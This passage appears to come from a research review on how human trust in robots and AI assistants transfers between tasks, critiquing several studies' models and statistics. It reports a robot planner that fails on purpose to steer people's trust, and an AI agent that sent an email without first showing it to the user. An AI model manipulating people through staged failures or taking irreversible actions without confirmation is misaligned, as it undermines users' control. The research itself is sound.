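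For "Navigate to the moon", the same model predicted trust of 0.83, or about 6 out of 7. The description begins like an ordinary navigation task, and averaged word vectors contain nothing about what is physically possible. Soh and colleagues acknowledge this failure and suggest more informative task descriptions, which would work with the same models. A household robot could have the same problem in less obvious cases. "Pick up the pan" and "pick up the hot pan" differ by one word, and the model has no reliable way to account for how much that word matters to the person watching.

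## What have later researchers made of the findings and the models?

Later researchers have cited the work of Soh and colleagues as background, used its Gaussian process (GP) model as a benchmark, and tested newer models on its data. Tests of its main finding with new participants have given mixed results.

In *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026) searched the literature from 2013 to 2023 and found 101 papers that introduce a trust model for a robot and report an experiment testing it. Some of these models predict how far a person trusts a robot, and others how far a robot should trust a person.

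*Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020), which Soh co-wrote, mentions trust transfer as background but leaves it out of its method. Its robot helps a person with a shopping list that the robot can't see, and tries to teach the person what it can and can't do. For each action, the robot estimates how often the person expects the action to succeed, and each success or failure changes the estimate for that action only. The robot earns a bonus when the estimate is close to the action's real success rate. The method led to higher scores in a study with 28 people.

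### Capability and intention

Xie and colleagues, a team that included three of the journal article's four authors, studied the robot's intentions, which the original experiment had left out. Participants first saw how well a simulated drone searched for targets in good and bad weather. They then decided whether to let it make maps and fight fires, without seeing how it did on those tasks.

Mapping needed the same ability as searching, which was taking photographs in difficult weather, but didn't involve a choice between a safe and a risky location. Fire-fighting involved that choice but needed a different ability. So beliefs about the drone's capability should carry over better to mapping, and beliefs about its tendency to take risks should carry over better to fire-fighting.

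Among the 200 people who thought they were working with a robot, ratings of its capability on a scale from 0 to 100 differed by 14 points between searching and mapping, and by 17 between searching and fire-fighting (p = 0.02). Ratings of its intention, meaning its taste for risk, differed by 22 points between searching and mapping, and by 16 between searching and fire-fighting (p < 0.01). Xie and colleagues conclude that the two beliefs transfer separately. The two capability gaps differ by only three points, though, and the evidence for intention is stronger.

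Intention also mattered when people decided whether to hand over control. Xie and colleagues compared statistical models of these decisions using AIC, a score that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. Compared with the full model, the score was worse by 84 without intention, by 39 without capability, and by 82 when the model used only overall trust.

"Intention" has a narrow meaning here. People who preferred the risky location were more willing to delegate to a drone they saw as a risk-taker, and cautious people were less willing. People lost points for taking over, so anyone who expected the drone to pick the location they wanted had little reason to do so. The result may be due more to this expected agreement than to any judgement about the drone's motives. Even so, something besides trust in the drone's capability affected people's decisions, and even a perfect prediction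 of that trust would not have captured it.

Another 200 people were told that a human player was flying the drone, although the same software made the choices. They reported more trust than the robot group but did not delegate significantly more often. This is another reason to be cautious about experiments that rely only on ratings.

### Describing tasks by what they require

Soh and colleagues' models compare tasks by the words that describe them, and because of this, one model predicted high trust in a household robot sent to the moon. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan instead described tasks by the abilities they require. In their model, each task requires a certain level of each ability, from 0 to 1. The person doesn't know the robot's actual level but believes it lies within a range.

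The range starts as 0 to 1. If the robot succeeds at a task whose requirement falls inside the range, the lower limit rises to that requirement. If it fails, the upper limit falls to it. Surprising results outside the range widen it. Success at a task that seemed too hard raises the upper limit, and failure at one that seemed easy lowers the lower limit.

In the simplest version, which the researchers intended for robots that judge people, trust is 1 for tasks below the range and 0 for tasks above it. Inside the range, it falls in a straight line. Here is an invented example with one ability, in which the robot attempts a task that requires 0.6:

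| Level the task requires | Trust at the start | Trust after success at 0.6 | Trust after failure at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

To predict people's trust in robots, the Michigan researchers replaced the sharp limits with smooth curves. Both versions of the model include difficulty from the start, whereas Soh and colleagues had to add it to the GP. People asked what a trip to the moon requires would presumably give it a very high number, so this approach should avoid that mistake too.

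The update rule has a weakness when a task needs several abilities. Suppose a self-driving car fails at a task that requires 0.3 for sensing and 0.9 for processing. If both ranges still run from 0 to 1, the upper limits fall to 0.3 and 0.9. The person now thinks the car's sensors are poor, although its processing more likely caused the failure.

The researchers tested the model online with 284 people. Each participant rated how much sensing and processing four driving tasks required, then watched videos of a simulated car succeeding or failing at three of them. After each video, they rated their trust in the car to perform the fourth. The mean absolute error was 0.196 for the Michigan model, 0.220 for Soh and colleagues' GP and 0.280 for a single-number model similar to OPTIMo. The Michigan model's advantage over the GP is about 0.14 points on a seven-point scale.

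The comparison favours the Michigan model, because it used each participant's own ratings of the tasks, while the GP had only written descriptions that were the same for everyone. So it isn't clear whether the Michigan model did better because it compared tasks by the abilities they require or because it had information about each participant. The researchers also left out the hybrid, the most accurate model in the original tests.

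The more encouraging result for Soh and colleagues is that the GP beat the single-number model by about 0.36 points on the seven-point scale. The plain GP had barely beaten a single number on the original data. A different team found this larger gap with almost nine times as many people, which supports letting predicted trust vary by task. Part of the gap could still come from predicting that people trust the car less with some tasks from the outset.

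### Language models as a substitute

Zhang and Soh (2023), in *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, asked whether a trust model needs to be trained on trust data. They gave two language models written descriptions of the original experiment, a participant's earlier ratings and the two demonstrations, and had them predict the participant's next rating.

OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had a mean absolute error of 0.158, compared with 0.159 for the hybrid. FLAN-T5-XXL, a much smaller open model, did worse at 0.211. It tended to repeat the person's earlier rating, apparently because the question was laid out like a list of examples to copy. When Zhang and Soh reworded the question, its error fell to 0.165. Both models are long out of date, so these results are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

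The near-tie with the hybrid is also less informative than it looks, because the language models were given each participant's ratings of the same tasks from before the demonstrations, and the hybrid was not. The hybrid's scores match those Soh and colleagues published for new tasks, which cover ratings from both before and after the demonstrations, whereas the language models predicted only the later ratings. Zhang and Soh warn that the models' training data may have included the original data or papers about it, since both were public.

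The smaller model's first attempt is a useful rough baseline. It mostly copied earlier ratings, so its error of 0.211 is close to the error from assuming that the demonstrations changed nothing. The larger model's error was a quarter lower.

Zhang and Soh then used text-davinci-003 to plan a robot's actions. In a simulation of the table-clearing task, the best version scored 6.17, the same as the trust-POMDP. They also ran an experiment in which 65 people watched videos of a robot arm passing them dirty utensils and chose whether to let it continue. The robot could handle a spatula, a whisk and scissors, but it always dropped the knife, which carried a ten-point penalty.

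The first group had a robot that ignored trust. The second group had a robot that used the language model and could fail on purpose. If a participant let it pass the first two utensils, it offered the scissors by the wrong end to make the participant more careful about the knife. In the second group, 9 of 32 people let the robot pass the knife, compared with 21 of 33 in the first, and average scores were better (−1.88 versus −4.24, p = 0.042). Chen and colleagues had only simulated this kind of deliberate failure, but here it worked on people.

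It is also good evidence that distrust transfers in decisions as well as in ratings. Of the 20 people who saw the deliberate failure with the scissors, 18 intervened in the knife task, compared with only one of the 15 who saw the other robot pass the scissors properly. Earlier choices determined who was in each subgroup, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is very large.

Some participants didn't behave as the planner predicted. Five took the whisk themselves, so the robot inferred that they wouldn't trust it with the knife either and offered to handle the knife next. They let it, explaining that the knife's handle was like the spatula's, while the whisk's was shorter and looked harder to grip. A model that represents the objects only by the words "whisk" and "knife" can't account for this difference.

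### Does similarity explain transfer?

Law and colleagues, who ran three studies at Tufts University, pose the most direct challenge to Soh and colleagues. In the first study, 26 people spent three minutes in a virtual spaceship with a robot that repaired damaged tubes. They then moved to a virtual warehouse and rated the same robot on ten new tasks. Another 25 people saw only the warehouse. If trust transfers, the first group should have trusted the robot more.

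Law and colleagues found that people who had worked with the robot hardly trusted it more than those who hadn't. The median of people's average trust ratings was 3.4 out of 5 in the first group and 3.3 in the second (p = 0.15). The exception was fixing broken equipment, for which median trust was 3.5 in the first group and 2 in the second (p = 0.006). This was one of three tasks designed to resemble the robot's work on the spaceship. The other two, patrolling for open boxes and closing boxes with a drill, showed no significant difference.

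Law and colleagues suggest this was because the robot had a welder that came out of its torso, which only people who had been on the spaceship knew about. Their second study fits this explanation. Another 29 people worked with a faulty robot that misheard an instruction, failed to recognise a damaged tube and got its welder stuck. These people had still seen the welder, and their median trust in the robot to fix equipment was 3, higher than among people who had never seen it work.

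Neither study rules out transfer. Each had about 25 people per group, enough to reliably detect only large differences. The faulty robot made its mistakes during a practice session and then completed the repair, so people had little reason to lose trust in it. Law and colleagues also compared trust levels between groups, whereas Soh and colleagues measured how much each person's ratings changed. People vary widely in how much they trust robots, and that variation can hide a modest effect when each person gives only one set of ratings.

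The third study directly tested whether task similarity predicts trust. Online, 52 participants watched the robot complete one warehouse task and rated their trust in it for another. They did this for four pairs of tasks, then rated how similar the tasks in each pair were, which participants in the original experiment had not been asked to do. Overall, similarity did not predict trust (p = 0.15). The correlation was positive for 12 people, negative for 23 and absent for 17.

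Law and colleagues infer that transfer depends on the individual rather than on the tasks. The split between 23 negative and 12 positive correlations is weak evidence for that, because each person's correlation comes from only four pairs. With four points, a correlation must be above 0.95 or below −0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. Random variation alone would give some people a positive correlation and others a negative one, and it would produce a split at least this uneven about 9% of the time.

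The choice of tasks could also have hidden an effect. One pair of similar tasks was welcoming delivery people and giving them product information, while a dissimilar pair was identifying broken products and stacking boxes. Someone who thinks robots are bad at conversation and good at lifting would trust the robot more in the dissimilar pair, regardless of what they learned from the videos. A trust rating before each video would have controlled for this.

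The third study shows that similarity is a poor guide to how much people trust a robot when the tasks also differ in other ways, but it doesn't overturn Soh and colleagues' result. It also doesn't settle whether people follow different rules when they transfer trust. Researchers would need many more ratings from each person to find out.

### Carry-over between tasks for general-purpose AI

The same question now arises for AI assistants that do many jobs through one interface. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied it with 240 people in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They don't cite Soh and colleagues. Participants worked with a simulated assistant on three tasks in random order. The assistant was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Participants estimated its chance of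 being right before each task and after each of the task's ten questions.

People who finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with one about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational because they assume that a rational person would start over with each unrelated task. But under Soh and colleagues' GP model, a person who thinks that a system's abilities tend to be correlated would follow Bayes' rule by carrying over some of what they have learned.

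The 3-point figure could also reflect differences between people, since someone optimistic about AI will give high estimates at the end of one task and at the start of the next even if nothing carries over. Biswas and colleagues found that starting estimates were 8.4 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. When they compared each person only with themselves, the carry-over shrank to 0.4 points for every 10 and was no longer significant (p = 0.41).

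That check also has a problem, because it uses only two starting estimates per person, from the second and third tasks. Someone who begins the second task with an unusually high estimate will tend to finish it high too. Their starting estimate for the third task will then probably look low by comparison, which lowers the result even if beliefs do carry over. The check therefore casts doubt on the 3-point figure but doesn't show that the true figure is zero.

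The assistant's actual accuracy gives a cleaner test because the tasks came in random order, so a person's general optimism had no effect on which task they had just done. People who had just seen 90% accuracy began the next task with an estimate about 5 points higher than people who had just seen 30% (p < 0.001). The effect is small on a 100-point scale, but it supports Soh and colleagues' claim that some trust transfers even between very different tasks, which their own experiment had no comparison group to back up. However, the 90% always came from the picture questions and the 30% from grammar, so something else about those tasks could have influenced people.

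Biswas and colleagues also provide better evidence on whether people follow Bayes' rule. Soh and colleagues' GP had assumed that everyone starts with the same beliefs, whereas Biswas and colleagues estimated how firmly each participant held their starting belief by asking what they would believe if the next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Participants then changed their estimates by only about half as much as the rule required. The true shortfall may be smaller, since errors in estimating their starting beliefs would also make them look slow to change.

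In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files and send emails, for five everyday tasks. They conclude that the students adjusted their trust to each task instead of holding one level of trust in the agent. This appears at first to contradict the idea that trust carries over from one task to another.

Most of that variation comes from one task. Average trust was between 3.8 and 3.95 out of 5 for finding a deadline, comparing internships, planning a schedule and checking an assignment, but only 3.1 for emailing a professor. The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students raised this as a concern. Pochampally and colleagues argue that trust fell because an email can't be taken back and someone else sees it. The students rated the email as the agent's least successful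 task, which could also have lowered their trust.

The students rated each task after doing it, so the study can't show whether their experience with one task affected their trust in the next. Its result is compatible with trust carrying over, because trust also differs between tasks in Soh and colleagues' models, where experience with one task affects trust in others. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that beliefs about an agent's competence may carry over while people decide task by task how much freedom to give it. For example, many of the students thought the email was good but still wanted to be asked before it was sent.
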